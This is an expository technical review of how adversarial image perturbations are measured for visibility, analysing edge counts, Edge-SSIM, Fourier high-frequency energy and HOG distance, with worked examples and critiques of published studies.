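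Edge counts can also miss colour changes when the edges are computed from a greyscale image. The standard conversion to greyscale adds 0.299 of the red value, 0.587 of the green and 0.114 of the blue. If an attacker raises red by 60 levels and lowers green by about 31, the grey value hardly changes. A patch of a traffic sign could therefore become visibly redder while the edge map stayed the same.

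### Edges that move or change places

Comparing pictures one at a time prevents gains in one picture from cancelling losses in another, but gains and losses can still cancel within a picture. Suppose a perturbation fills in the lower loop of an 8 and adds a separate white blob in the corner. The digit loses an inner contour and the blob adds an outer one, so the contour count stays the same, even though a person would notice both changes. The number of contours and the number of edge pixels can also both stay the same if an attacker moves the arrow on a traffic sign a few pixels to the left.

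Comparing the two edge maps position by position would catch these cases. Heng, Zhou and Jiang (2018) proposed such a measure, Edge-SSIM, in *Harmonic Adversarial Attack Method*. They compute the Laplacian of each picture, which shows how much each pixel differs from the average of its neighbours and so highlights edges and fine detail. They then compare the two Laplacian maps with SSIM, a standard index of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures.

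Cosgrove and Yuille compared the edges in 200 photographs before and after an attack that changed pixels by up to 16 grey levels. The average absolute value of the Laplacian, a measure of the total amount of edge, rose from 37.2 to 45.4. They described this 22% increase as a small effect. Edge-SSIM, which compares edges position by position, fell from 1 to 0.34, so the arrangement of the edges changed much more than their total amount.

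Comparing edges position by position can instead show a large change where a viewer would probably see none. If an outline of 77 pixels moves sideways by one pixel, as many as 77 edge pixels disappear and 77 new ones appear.

A cruder option is to record the average position of the edges. Etim and Szefer did this for photographs of five road signs in *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2024), using the mean column and row of all the edge pixels on the sign. If a tenth of the edge pixels move 30 columns to the right, this "center of gravity" moves 3 columns to the right, while both kinds of edge count stay the same. But if two equal edges move the same distance in opposite directions, neither the center nor the counts change. Etim and Szefer also reported the total number of edge pixels, which they called "edge length", a clearer term for that quantity than "edge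 count".

Etim and Szefer perturbed the signs by pasting on pictures of maple, oak and poplar leaves, which covered between a tenth and half of the sign's area. Each leaf made the classifier label a merge sign as a pedestrian crossing with at least 96% confidence. Anyone who looked at the sign would notice a leaf of that size, although Etim and Szefer describe such changes as "nearly imperceptible to human observers". A leaf still suits an attacker, because a driver who sees it has no reason to suspect that someone put it there.

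### Harmonic perturbations

Heng and colleagues tried to build perturbations that contain no edges. They reasoned that human vision is very sensitive to edges, so an attack that avoids them could change pixels greatly and still look natural.

Their perturbations are based on harmonic functions, which satisfy Laplace's equation:

∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² = 0

A simple example of a harmonic function is h = x² − y². Its second derivatives in x and y are 2 and −2, so their sum, the Laplacian, is zero at every point. An edge detector that marks large values of the Laplacian would detect no edges in it. The attack rescales a function like this to run from −1 to 1, multiplies it by ε, and adds it to the picture. It then adjusts the function's parameters step by step to lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label.

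To make the attack more flexible, Heng and colleagues also let it stretch the horizontal and vertical axes by different amounts, which weakens the mathematical guarantee. For example, stretching x by a factor of 2 turns x² − y² into 4x² − y², which is still smooth but no longer harmonic, because its second derivatives add up to 6 rather than 0.

The Canny detector uses first derivatives and not the Laplacian, so a perturbation with zero Laplacian can still change the edge count. The effect is usually small because the perturbation varies gradually. One example is x² − y² with an ε of 24 in a picture 224 pixels wide and high, with x and y running from −1 to 1. This perturbation brightens the middle of the left and right sides by 24 grey levels and darkens the middle of the top and bottom by the same amount. It changes by less than half a grey level between neighbouring pixels, and its Sobel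 response is always below 5. The edge count can change only where the original gradient was close to a threshold, or where two neighbouring gradients were almost equal before thinning.

Heng and colleagues asked 14 viewers aged 19 to 25 which of two altered pictures had better visual quality, using 100 pairs for each comparison between attacks. Both pictures in a pair came from the same original and had perturbations of nearly equal relative size. An attack won a pair if it got a majority of the votes. The version that changes all three colour channels equally won 96 pairs against FGSM and 99 against BIM, which repeats the FGSM step. It won 54 against DeepFool and 50 against C&W, about what chance would give. The version that changes each colour channel separately won only 37 pairs against DeepFool and 29 against C&W.

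Edge-SSIM ranked the harmonic pictures above those from DeepFool and C&W at the same perturbation size, but viewers either had no clear preference or, for the version with separate colour channels, mostly preferred the pictures with more disturbed edges. Avoiding edges seems to help compared with crude noise, but an edge-based measure overstates the benefit when the competing perturbations are already faint. The viewers judged quality, so their votes do not show whether anyone could have identified the altered picture beside its original.

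Some harmonic perturbations are visible even without the original. Heng and colleagues show such failures at ε values of 16 and 24 in pictures of sky and sea, for example, where the plain background exposes regular stripes or patches of colour that texture can mask elsewhere. They recommend a smaller ε for such pictures, and functions without a regular pattern.

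## High-frequency energy

Heng and colleagues' harmonic perturbations hardly affect an edge count because they change so little from one pixel to the next. The second measure proposed by Jang and colleagues assesses this change directly, by separating the parts of a perturbation that vary gradually across the picture from those that vary rapidly and calculating the size of the rapid parts.

### The Fourier transform of a picture

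The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform rewrites a grid of numbers as a sum of waves. For a picture f that is M pixels wide and N pixels high, it computes

F(k, l) = Σₓ Σᵧ f(x, y) · exp[−2πi(kx/M + ly/N)]

for every whole number k from 0 to M − 1 and l from 0 to N − 1. The sums run over all columns x and rows y, and i is the square root of −1. Each result is called a coefficient, and it describes a wave that repeats k times across the picture and l times down it. The coefficient's magnitude gives the strength of the wave, and its angle gives the position of the crests. A 28 × 28 picture has 784 pixels and 784 coefficients, and the reverse transform recovers every pixel exactly.

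F(0, 0) is the sum of all the pixel values. With k = 1 and l = 0, brightness rises and falls once across the width. With k = 14 and l = 0, light and dark columns alternate, which is the fastest wave a 28-pixel grid can hold because each repeat needs at least two pixels. The coefficients from k = 15 to k = 27 represent the frequencies −13 to −1, so the waves get slower again as k increases. Spatial frequency therefore runs from 0 to 0.5 cycles per pixel in each direction.

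Low frequencies in an image represent the broad areas of light and dark that remain after heavy blurring, while high frequencies represent fine texture, speckle and the sharpness of edges.

### What each version of the measure keeps

Jang and colleagues apply the transform to the perturbation alone, discard the low-frequency coefficients, and take the L2 norm of the remaining magnitudes. They count a coefficient as low-frequency only if its frequency is below 0.25 cycles per pixel both horizontally and vertically, which means the wave takes more than four pixels to repeat in either direction. Because this cutoff is halfway up each frequency range, the measure keeps three quarters of the coefficients.

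Because the cutoff is abrupt, adding six vertical stripes with an amplitude of 0.2 across a 28 × 28 picture gives a score of zero, while adding eight gives about 111, although the two patterns look much alike. The region of discarded frequencies is also square, so the measure can discard a finer pattern and keep a coarser one. It discards a diagonal wave at 0.24 cycles per pixel in each direction, which has a frequency of 0.34 along the line in which it varies, but keeps vertical stripes at 0.26.

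The 2017 measure discards low frequencies on the assumption that attacks corrupt only a picture's details. Khormali and colleagues accepted this assumption for well-designed attacks, but argued that if a perturbation does alter the general shape, discarding the low frequencies removes the evidence. Their 2020 version therefore keeps every coefficient. They were right that the 2017 measure would miss such perturbations, but keeping every coefficient has a worse problem.

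### The overlap with the L2 norm

Parseval's theorem relates the size of a picture's Fourier transform to the size of the picture itself:

Σ |F(k, l)|² = MN · Σ |f(x, y)|²

The squares add up so neatly because the waves are independent of one another. Squaring a sum of waves produces the square of each wave plus products of different waves, and over the whole grid those products add up to zero. For a perturbation δ on an N × N picture, taking square roots gives

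‖F‖₂ = N · ‖δ‖₂.

The 2020 version is therefore the L2 norm multiplied by 28 for MNIST and by 32 for a single-channel 32 × 32 picture, so it contains no information about frequency. For example, raising all four pixels of a 2 × 2 picture by 1 gives coefficients of 4, 0, 0 and 0, while changing them by +1 and −1 in a chessboard pattern gives 0, 0, 0 and 4. The first perturbation has the lowest possible frequency and the second the highest, but both have a Fourier norm of 4.

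This also affects Khormali and colleagues' attack, which minimises all their measures together, with a weight of 0.4 on the distance between the two pictures and 0.2 on the Fourier norm. If that distance is the L2 norm, the Fourier term on MNIST only increases the weight on the same distance by 0.2 × 28 = 5.6, to a total of 6.0.

Their published figures do not follow the identity. On MNIST, the Fourier norm divided by the reported distance should be 28 for every attack, even after averaging over images, because the ratio is the same for each image. It is instead 27.2 for their own attack, 24.5 for JSMA, 17.0 for C&W and between 5.1 and 5.5 for the other three. On CIFAR-10, adding the quality measures to their attack's goals lowered the Fourier norm from 56.24 to 36.2 but raised the distance from 3.1 to 3.2, although the two should rise and fall together.

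Khormali and colleagues don't explain the units. The values in the distance column can't be ordinary L2 norms for images with brightness from 0 to 1, because changing a 28 × 28 image from all black to all white gives a norm of only 28, and FGSM's average distance is 34.6. Treating them as squared norms doesn't help, because C&W's Fourier norm would then be larger than its distance allows. Different brightness scales or sets of images might account for the mismatch, but until someone explains it, the column is hard to use as either a Fourier measure or a norm.

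The 2017 version does carry some information about frequency. If h is the fraction of the perturbation's squared size that lies in the coefficients it keeps, then

high-frequency energy = N · ‖δ‖₂ · √h.

White noise, in which every pixel changes independently at random, spreads its energy evenly over the coefficients on average, so it has h = 0.75 and keeps √0.75, about 0.87, of its full norm. A perturbation made entirely of high frequencies keeps its full norm, so the frequency factor matters little for speckled perturbations. The size factor can vary much more. If one attack's perturbation has four times the L2 norm of another's, its h would have to be sixteen times smaller for the two scores to be equal.

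DeepFool and NewtonFool, which aim for a small L2 norm, therefore have an advantage. A perturbation of an MNIST digit with an L2 norm of 0.5 can't score above 14, whatever its pattern. The two attacks' low scores in the 2017 comparison could largely have been predicted from their L2 norms. To measure frequency alone, a researcher could report h, which stays the same when the perturbation doubles in strength, and give the norm separately.

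### Worked cases

Uniform brightening scores zero in the 2017 version because that version discards F(0, 0). If every pixel of a 28 × 28 picture rises by 0.2, F(0, 0) is 784 × 0.2 = 156.8. Every other coefficient is zero, because the crests and troughs of a wave cancel when all the pixels change equally.

The example works only if every pixel can brighten by the full amount. In an MNIST digit the strokes are already close to white, so the software clips them at 1 and only the background brightens by the full amount. The perturbation then contains the digit's outline, so the score is above zero.

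A single pixel that changes by 1 has the opposite effect. Only one term in the sum is nonzero, so all 784 coefficients have a magnitude of 1. The full norm is √784 = 28, and after the cut it is √588, or about 24. The MNIST averages in the 2017 study, roughly 5 to 50, are plausible on this scale. If brightness ran from 0 to 255, one white dot would score over 6,000.

| Perturbation of a 28 × 28 picture | L2 norm | 2017 score | 2020 score |
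|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel rises by 0.2 | 5.6 | 0 | 156.8 |
| The left half rises by 0.2 | 4.0 | at most 19 | 110.9 |
| One pixel rises by 1 | 1.0 | about 24 | 28 |
| Chessboard of +0.2 and −0.2 | 5.6 | 156.8 | 156.8 |

Brightening only the left half of a plain grey picture creates a sharp boundary down the middle that anyone could see without the original. Only about 3% of the change's energy is at high frequencies, so it scores lower than a change to one pixel. The chessboard has the highest frequency the grid allows and gets the maximum score for its L2 norm. The Canny detector finds no edges inside such a pattern, so edge counts and high-frequency energy give opposite results for it.

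Neither Fourier version accounts for where in the image a perturbation falls. Sliding a perturbation sideways, with the columns that leave one edge returning at the other, changes the phases of its Fourier coefficients but not their magnitudes. The same noise therefore scores the same in a smooth sky as in a field of rocks, although it is much easier to see in the sky.

### Whether perturbations are mostly high-frequency

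A common assumption is that attacks corrupt detail and spare the general shape. *FeatureLens*, a detector that compares the energy in three Fourier bands, relies on a similar assumption. The assumption holds at least roughly for many ordinary attacks, but not for adversarial perturbations in general.

The same attack can get a different high-frequency energy score depending on how the classifier was trained. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) compared perturbations made on two ImageNet models, one trained normally and one trained on data that included adversarial examples (adversarial training). Perturbations made on the adversarially trained model had more low-frequency energy.

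A perturbation's high-frequency energy also depends on the method of attack. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes an attack that works through a variational autoencoder, a network that turns a compressed code back into a picture. The decoder tends to produce smooth, structured changes, so the perturbation's energy is concentrated near zero frequency. Attacks that adjust pixels directly keep a wider range of high frequencies. At the same L2 norm, the smooth perturbation would score better on the 2017 measure whether or not people could see it.

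An attacker can also choose which frequencies to perturb. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) restricted PGD to low or high frequencies when attacking models that answer questions about pictures. On 400 samples, with perturbations limited to eight grey levels, the low-frequency attack succeeded 79% of the time and the high-frequency attack 82%.

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, ran a more detailed version of this test using the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a relative of the Fourier transform that builds a picture from cosine waves alone. They restricted the momentum method to low, middle, high or randomly selected frequencies, with the same number of coefficients in each case. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the low-frequency attack beat the other three restricted attacks in every setting. It also often beat the unrestricted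 attack against classifiers with adversarial training, though the unrestricted attack did better against an undefended classifier. The best defences from a 2017 competition gave almost no extra protection from the low-frequency attack.

In one of their CIFAR-10 tests, they limited the perturbation to the lowest 16 of the 32 DCT frequencies in each direction, which is almost exactly the part that Jang and colleagues discard in their 2017 measure. The classifier had adversarial training and got 12.9% of unaltered pictures wrong. With changes of up to eight grey levels, the limited attack succeeded on 46.4% of the pictures, compared with 54.6% for an unrestricted attack. An attack on 32 × 32 pictures can therefore keep most of its power while putting nearly all its energy into frequencies that the 2017 measure does not count.

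### Which frequencies people see

Even if every attack produced high frequencies, a score based on them would test visibility only if people notice those frequencies. Vision scientists study this with gratings, which are striped patterns whose brightness varies as a smooth wave. A grating's contrast is the difference between its highest and lowest luminance divided by their sum. Sensitivity is 1 divided by the contrast at the detection threshold, and the contrast sensitivity function gives the sensitivity at each spatial frequency.

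In good light, adults' contrast sensitivity typically peaks at around 2 to 5 cycles per degree of visual angle, where many people can detect a contrast of about half a per cent. Sensitivity falls for coarser stripes, and falls steeply for finer ones until they merge into an even grey at roughly 50 to 60 cycles per degree. These figures are approximate and vary with the brightness of the screen, the size of the pattern and the observer's eyesight.

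The eye's scale is in cycles per degree, but the 2017 cut is 0.25 cycles per pixel. Multiplying cycles per pixel by the number of pixels in one degree of the observer's view gives cycles per degree. The number of pixels per degree grows in proportion to the viewing distance, so moving twice as far from a screen doubles every frequency in the picture, measured in cycles per degree. The table shows where the 2017 cut falls in four situations, along with the finest horizontal or vertical wave the picture can hold.

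| Viewing situation | Pixels per degree | 2017 cut (cycles per degree) | Finest wave (cycles per degree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-pixel picture enlarged to 14.2 degrees | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 28-pixel digit printed 2 cm wide, read at 40 cm | 9.8 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Picture at original size on a screen with 0.25 mm pixels, seen from 61 cm | 43 | 11 | 21 |
| 299-pixel photograph printed 2 cm wide, read at 40 cm | 104 | 26 | 52 |

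The 2017 measure suits the printed digit well. The frequencies it keeps, from 2.4 to 4.9 cycles per degree, are close to the ones people see best. This is also roughly how a reader sees MNIST examples in a paper, which may be why the assumption seemed natural. In the enlarged picture, every wave is coarser than the eye's best range, so finer waves are easier to see and the measure at least favours the right end. (Software that draws each pixel as a solid square adds sharp boundaries, which contain still higher frequencies.)

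When an image is viewed at original size on a screen, people see waves best if they repeat about every 9 to 21 pixels. Jang and colleagues' measure discards all of these waves and keeps only higher frequencies, where sensitivity is already declining. In the small printed photograph, the finest waves are at the limit of eyesight. The same perturbation can therefore be obvious on a screen and invisible in print, while its score stays the same.

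Contrast sensitivity also doesn't fully determine visibility, because observers in these experiments look at stripes on a plain background, with no texture to mask them. *Perception Improvement for Free* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) uses a model of the just noticeable difference that includes both sensitivity and masking. The model divides a picture into blocks, transforms each one and sets a limit for each coefficient by multiplying two factors, one for the eye's sensitivity at that frequency and one for masking by the block's contents.

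Wang and colleagues used such limits to shape attacks and found that limits on frequencies generally gave better-looking images than limits on pixels. The limits do not guarantee invisibility. They let the pixel-based attack exceed its limits because informal checks suggested that doing so occasionally did not make the changes much more visible.

The same idea could repair the Fourier measure. A researcher could multiply each coefficient by the eye's sensitivity at its frequency before taking the norm, instead of keeping some coefficients and discarding others. Parseval's theorem would no longer reduce the result to the L2 norm, because the weights would differ between frequencies. The researcher would also have to state the viewing distance, which the 2017 measure leaves out.

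### The case for penalising low frequencies

Some researchers regard low-frequency changes as the visible ones. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* that low frequencies hold a picture's basic structure, while high frequencies hold trivial detail and noise. Their attack, SSAH, penalises changes to the low frequencies but not to the high ones.

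Luo and colleagues separate low and high frequencies with a wavelet transform, which, unlike the Fourier transform, also records where in the picture each component lies. The transform produces one low-frequency component and three high-frequency ones. They discard the high-frequency components, rebuild the original and perturbed pictures from the low-frequency one, and add up the differences between them. They use the Haar wavelet, so rebuilding a picture replaces each 2 × 2 block of pixels with its average.

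A quarter of the wavelet coefficients count as low-frequency, the same share as in the 2017 cut. The two research groups divided low from high frequencies at almost the same point, but the 2017 measure penalises high-frequency changes and the other penalises low-frequency ones. In the worked cases above, the chessboard of +0.2 and −0.2 gets the highest 2017 score, but its low-frequency penalty is zero because the changes average to zero in every block. Uniform brightening scores zero on the 2017 measure, while all of it counts towards the low-frequency penalty.

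The contradiction also appears in real attacks. On ImageNet, Luo and colleagues report an L2 norm of 1.51 for C&W and 1.81 for SSAH, with low-frequency parts of 0.67 and 0.06. The squared norms of the low- and high-frequency parts add up to the squared norm of the whole perturbation, so the high-frequency parts are roughly 1.35 for C&W and 1.81 for SSAH. C&W therefore scores better on high-frequency energy, while SSAH scores better on the low-frequency measure by a factor of eleven. Some of the other L2 figures are too large for the pixel limits that Luo and colleagues state, so the columns may hold squared norms, but C&W would still have the smaller high-frequency part.

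As evidence that SSAH is harder to see, Luo and colleagues offer printed examples and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a neural network's responses to the original and altered pictures. SSAH scored 3.90 and C&W scored 12.14 (lower is better). But most of this advantage came from parts of the attack other than the low-frequency penalty, since SSAH scored 4.63 without it. Adding the penalty also reduced the L2 norm of the perturbation from 2.34 to 1.81, so the remaining improvement could be due to a smaller perturbation as much as to a change of frequency.

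Their explanation also mixes frequency with location. They correctly point out that changes are harder to see among dense bubbles than on a smooth background, but a high-frequency pattern can fall on either. The penalty alone would allow a chessboard pattern across a clear sky. In their examples, the perturbation gathers around edges and complex textures, so masking may explain much of why it is hard to see.

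Sharma and colleagues give more direct evidence that low-frequency perturbations are visible. They printed adversarial pictures made with and without a restriction to low frequencies, under the same limit of 16 grey levels per pixel. They judged the unrestricted perturbations imperceptible and the low-frequency ones perceptible, but they relied on their own view of the figures and tested no observers. Equal pixel limits also do not ensure equal L2 norms. Shrinking the 299-pixel photographs to fit a page may have hidden fine speckle, which would favour the unrestricted attack. Even so, the finding is a clear counterexample to the idea that a perturbation with little high-frequency energy must be hard to see.

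The opposite view, that high frequencies are the visually salient part of a perturbation, is still in use. Cho, Ko and Kang (2026) adopt it in *SRAP*, which describes a way to protect face photographs from face-swapping software by adding a perturbation. They use singular value decomposition, which writes a grid of numbers as a sum of patterns ordered from strongest to weakest. Each pattern is the product of one profile across the picture and one profile down it. Their method keeps the 50 strongest patterns in each colour channel and drops the rest.

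Cho and colleagues measured the effect on PGD perturbations of ten 512×512-pixel face photographs. The 50 patterns they kept held 83% of the energy, and 93% of the energy they dropped was high-frequency. They separated low from high frequencies using JPEG's standard table for how coarsely to store each frequency.

By this definition, 42% of the energy in the complete perturbations was high-frequency. Under the cutoff applied to the JPEG table, 41 of the 64 frequencies in each block count as high, so white noise would have about 64% of its energy there. These PGD perturbations therefore contained less high-frequency energy than random noise of the same size, which is some evidence against the assumption that attacks mainly corrupt detail. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from ten photographs and an attack on a face-recognition network.

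Cho and colleagues say that these percentages link the dropped patterns to high frequencies but do not prove that every dropped pattern harms the picture's appearance. Removing 17% of the energy from a finished perturbation also lowers its L2 norm by about 9%, so the smaller change, as well as the missing high frequencies, could make the picture look cleaner. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to scale the perturbations to the same L2 norm and show them to observers at a fixed distance.

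## HOG distance

HOG distance, the third measure that Jang and colleagues proposed, roughly accounts for where a perturbation falls in the picture, because the HOG descriptor records the directions of brightness change separately for each small patch. High-frequency energy depends on how rapidly the perturbation varies, but not on its position.

Dalal and Triggs (2005) introduced the HOG descriptor in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* to find people in photographs. It separated people from backgrounds almost perfectly on an existing set of pedestrian pictures, so they made a harder set with more than 1,800 annotated images of people in many poses and settings.

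### How to compute the descriptor

Jang and colleagues took their main settings from the 2005 paper. With those settings, a program computes the descriptor of a greyscale picture in five steps:

1. At each pixel, it computes the size and direction of the image gradient from Gx and Gy, the plain differences between opposite neighbours, instead of using the Canny detector's Sobel filters.
2. It divides the picture into cells of 8 × 8 pixels.
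3. For each cell, it builds a histogram with nine bins, centred on 0°, 20°, 40° and so on up to 160°. Each pixel splits the size of its gradient between the two bins nearest to its direction, and the closer bin gets the larger share.
4. It groups the cells into overlapping blocks of 2 × 2, each one cell further along than the last. The four histograms in a block form a list v of 36 numbers, and the program divides v by √(‖v‖₂² + e²), which is roughly the length (L2 norm) of v. The small constant e prevents division by zero in a blank block.
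5. It joins the normalised lists from all the blocks into one long list, the descriptor.

The HOG distance between two pictures is the L2 norm of the difference between their descriptors.

The directions are unsigned, so they run only from 0° to 180°. Changes from dark to light and from light to dark along the same line have opposite gradients but go into the same bins. The range wraps around, so a gradient at 170° splits equally between the 160° bin and the 0° bin.

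As an example, take a cell in which only four pixels have a gradient:

| Gx | Gy | Size | Direction | Contribution to the histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0° | 0.60 to the 0° bin |
| −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 180°, treated as 0° | 0.60 to the 0° bin |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 53° | 0.17 to the 40° bin, 0.33 to the 60° bin |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90° | 0.10 to the 80° bin, 0.10 to the 100° bin |

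The histogram, from 0° to 160°, is 1.20, 0, 0.17, 0.33, 0.10, 0.10, 0, 0, 0. If the other three cells in the block are blank, v has a length of 1.26, and normalisation turns the 1.20 into 0.95. Doubling all four gradients would double both the histogram and the length of v, so the normalised numbers would stay the same.

HOG implementations differ. By default, the *hog* function in the Python library skimage uses blocks of 3 × 3 cells and L2-Hys normalisation, which normalises the list, caps large entries and normalises again. It also omits the Gaussian window that the original method used to weight the pixels in a block. Reproducing a HOG distance requires knowing the block size, the type of normalisation and the value of e. Jang and colleagues give the block size (2 × 2 cells) and the normalisation (the plain L2 formula above), but not e.

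### The scale of the number

Histogram entries are never negative, and a normalised block has a length of at most 1. The distance between two blocks is therefore at most √(1² + 1²) = √2, or about 1.41, which they reach when both have a length of 1 and no bin is filled in both. If one block is blank, the distance is at most 1. For two pictures with B blocks each, the maximum is √(2B), which a picture of broad vertical stripes and one of broad horizontal stripes would reach.

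| Picture size in pixels | Cells | Blocks | Numbers in the descriptor | Maximum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 | 3 × 3 | 4 | 144 | 2.83 |
| 32 × 32 | 4 × 4 | 9 | 324 | 4.24 |
| 64 × 128 | 8 × 16 | 105 | 3,780 | 14.5 |
| 299 × 299 | 37 × 37 | 1,296 | 46,656 | 50.9 |

Distances from pictures of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable. A distance of 0.5 is 18% of the maximum for an MNIST digit, 12% for a 32-pixel traffic sign and 1% for a 299-pixel photograph. The averages that Jang and colleagues report for their four attacks are higher on GTSRB (0.42 to 1.13) than on MNIST (0.34 to 0.86), but slightly lower as shares of the maximum (10–27% against 12–30%). Dividing every distance by its maximum, √(2B), would put them all on a scale from 0 to 1.

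The maximum distance also depends on block size. With skimage's default of 3 × 3 cells per block, a 28 × 28 picture has only one block, and the maximum falls to 1.41.

A width of 28 pixels also doesn't divide evenly into cells. Software that places cells starting from the top left corner leaves the last four rows and columns outside every cell. The first of those four columns still affects the gradients of the pixels to its left, but the other three have no effect on the HOG features. An attacker could turn all 84 pixels in the last three columns of an MNIST image white, and the HOG distance would be zero.

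### What a small distance guarantees

For one common type of detector, a simple inequality supports Jang and colleagues' argument that the detector should still find the object in a copy with a similar descriptor. A linear support vector machine (SVM) multiplies each number in the descriptor by a learned weight, adds up the products, and reports an object if the total exceeds a threshold. If h₁ and h₂ are the two descriptors and w is the list of weights, then

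|w · h₁ − w · h₂| ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖₂.

The total can therefore change by at most the length of w times the HOG distance. If w has length 2 and the original's total exceeds the threshold by 0.5, the detector will find the object in every copy within a distance of 0.25. It may also find the object in more distant copies if the change mostly affects numbers with small weights. Jang and colleagues did not run a detector on their pictures, so it is unclear whether the distances they measured were small enough for this guarantee to apply.

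A copy within the guaranteed distance keeps the local shape that the detector measures. This is little evidence about whether a person could see a difference, because a good descriptor for detection leaves out many things that people can see. A pedestrian detector, for example, has to find people in dark or light coats, in sun or shade. Dalal and Triggs studied each stage of the computation and concluded that relatively coarse spatial bins and good local contrast normalisation were both important for detecting people. These steps hide small movements and changes in contrast, respectively.

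### Visible changes with a distance near zero

Uniform changes in brightness or contrast barely affect the HOG distance. If an attacker replaces each brightness x with ax + b, where a is positive, the constant b does not change the gradients. The factor a multiplies every gradient, but the normalisation in step 4 cancels it, apart from a slight effect of e.

For a 28 × 28 digit in pure black and white, a = 0.5 and b = 0.25 turn black into dark grey and white into light grey. Every pixel changes by 0.25, or about 64 grey steps, and the L2 norm of the perturbation is 7.0, but the HOG distance is practically zero.

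In *HOGgles*, an earlier version of their work on reconstructing pictures from descriptors, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2013) scored each reconstruction against the original photograph with normalised cross-correlation. They used this measure because it ignores a constant shift or rescaling of brightness, neither of which HOG records.

A photographic negative replaces x with 1 − x. Every gradient keeps its size but reverses direction, and because the directions are unsigned, each gradient contributes to the same bins as before and the HOG distance is exactly zero. A Canny detector with fixed thresholds would also find the same edges in both pictures. Yet every pixel of the black-and-white digit changes by 1, so the L2 norm of the change is 28, the largest possible for a picture of that size. If the histogram had 18 bins covering the full 360°, the negative would move each contribution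 to the opposite bin. For a picture whose edges all face the same way, such as a single straight boundary between dark and light, the distance would then rise from zero to its maximum in every block that contains the boundary.

The simple filters in step 1 also miss a chessboard pattern with squares one pixel wide, for the same reason the Sobel filters do. Adding the pattern to a picture leaves every gradient unchanged, except perhaps at the border, as long as no pixel goes below 0 or above 1.

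HOG does not record colour either. For colour pictures, it is common to compute separate gradients for red, green and blue and keep the largest at each pixel. With this method, an attacker could turn a red stop sign blue by swapping the red and blue channels, without changing the descriptor. Vondrick and colleagues trained one of their methods to predict colours from HOG descriptors. It often coloured grass and sky correctly, because their textures correlate with particular colours, but it gave man-made objects arbitrary colours.

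Edges can also move within a cell without changing the HOG distance. In a plain 28 × 28 picture with one sharp vertical boundary between dark and light, only the two columns of pixels beside the boundary have a gradient. The histograms do not change as long as both columns stay inside the same column of cells, so the boundary can move by up to six pixels, more than a fifth of the picture's width, at a HOG distance of zero.

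Khormali and colleagues list invariance to geometric transformations among the properties of HOG. HOG is roughly invariant to small shifts, but not to rotation. If a straight edge's orientation matches the centre of a bin, rotating the edge by 20° moves all of its contributions into the next bin, so the histograms before and after the rotation share no filled bins.

### Invisible changes with a large distance

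When the vertical boundary is at the edge of the middle column of cells, moving it one more pixel puts half of its gradient into the next column. The HOG distance then jumps from zero to about 1.1, or 38% of the maximum. This one-pixel move would be much harder to notice than the six-pixel move that scored zero. Some versions of HOG share each pixel's contribution among neighbouring cells, which makes the jump less abrupt.

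Flat areas are a more serious problem. If an attacker brightens one pixel in the middle of a blank 28 × 28 picture by one grey step, its four neighbours each get a gradient of one grey step. They add 2 to the 0° bin and 1 each to the 80° and 100° bins, so v has a length of √6, or about 2.4 grey steps. Normalisation scales v to a length of 1, just as it would if the pixel had risen by 100 grey steps. The central cell belongs to all four blocks, so the HOG distance is √4 = 2, or 71% of the maximum. The L2 norm of the perturbation is 0.004, and nobody would see it on an ordinary screen.

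A faint change can even produce the maximum distance for a block. Suppose the left half of a block is one grey step darker than the right half, while in the altered copy the top half is one grey step darker than the bottom half. No pixel changes by more than one grey step, but all the gradients are at 0° in the original and at 90° in the copy, so the distance between the two blocks is √2, the maximum. The same amplification occurs in a real photograph of a dark room, where furniture appeared in a reconstruction by Vondrick and colleagues.

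The problem is limited in MNIST because few blocks are blank. All four contain the central cell, and most digits have a stroke in or near it. The problem is larger for pictures with plain areas, such as drawings, heavily compressed photographs and computer-generated scenes. In an ordinary photograph of the sky, camera noise creates faint gradients in every direction, so a little more noise would usually change a block's normalized histogram less than if the block were blank.

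An advantage of this sensitivity to flat areas is that a given speck changes the descriptor less when the contrast around it is higher. In a block with a vertical boundary of 100 grey steps through two of its cells, v has a length of about 2,260 grey steps, so the speck that changed a blank block's descriptor by 1 would change this one's by only about 0.001. HOG distance therefore partly accounts for masking by edges and texture, which neither Fourier version does.

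Unlike human vision, HOG distance has no threshold below which it ignores a change. A larger e would give the measure such a threshold. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, v for the speck has a length of only 0.0096. With e = 0.00001, normalisation raises that length to almost exactly 1, but with e = 0.1 the normalised length is about 0.1. A boundary in the same block where brightness changes by half the range would give v a length of about 11, which an e of 0.1 would barely affect. A researcher could choose e by measuring which faint changes observers can detect on a plain background, although the right value would depend on the viewing conditions.

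### Pictures reconstructed from descriptors

The reconstructions by Vondrick and colleagues provide evidence from real photographs about what HOG distance misses. Given a photograph's HOG descriptor y, they searched for a picture x whose descriptor φ(x) minimizes ‖φ(x) − y‖₂². This is the squared HOG distance between x and the original photograph, so they were looking for pictures that are nearly identical to the original by this measure.

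No formula can reverse the calculation, because many pictures share a descriptor. Adjusting the pixels step by step to reduce the distance gave poor results, which Vondrick and colleagues thought was probably because HOG is highly sensitive to noise and the search often gets stuck at solutions that no small adjustment improves. Their main method uses two dictionaries learned from about a million examples, one of small picture patterns and one of the corresponding descriptor patterns, with about a thousand entries each. It writes a new descriptor as a weighted sum of descriptor patterns, then adds up the corresponding picture patterns with the same weights.

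Ridge regression, a simpler statistical method, produced blurred pictures. Vondrick and colleagues explained that many pictures differing only by small shifts have the same HOG descriptor, and that the method returns roughly their average. The blur is indirect evidence that the HOG distance between many different pictures is zero.

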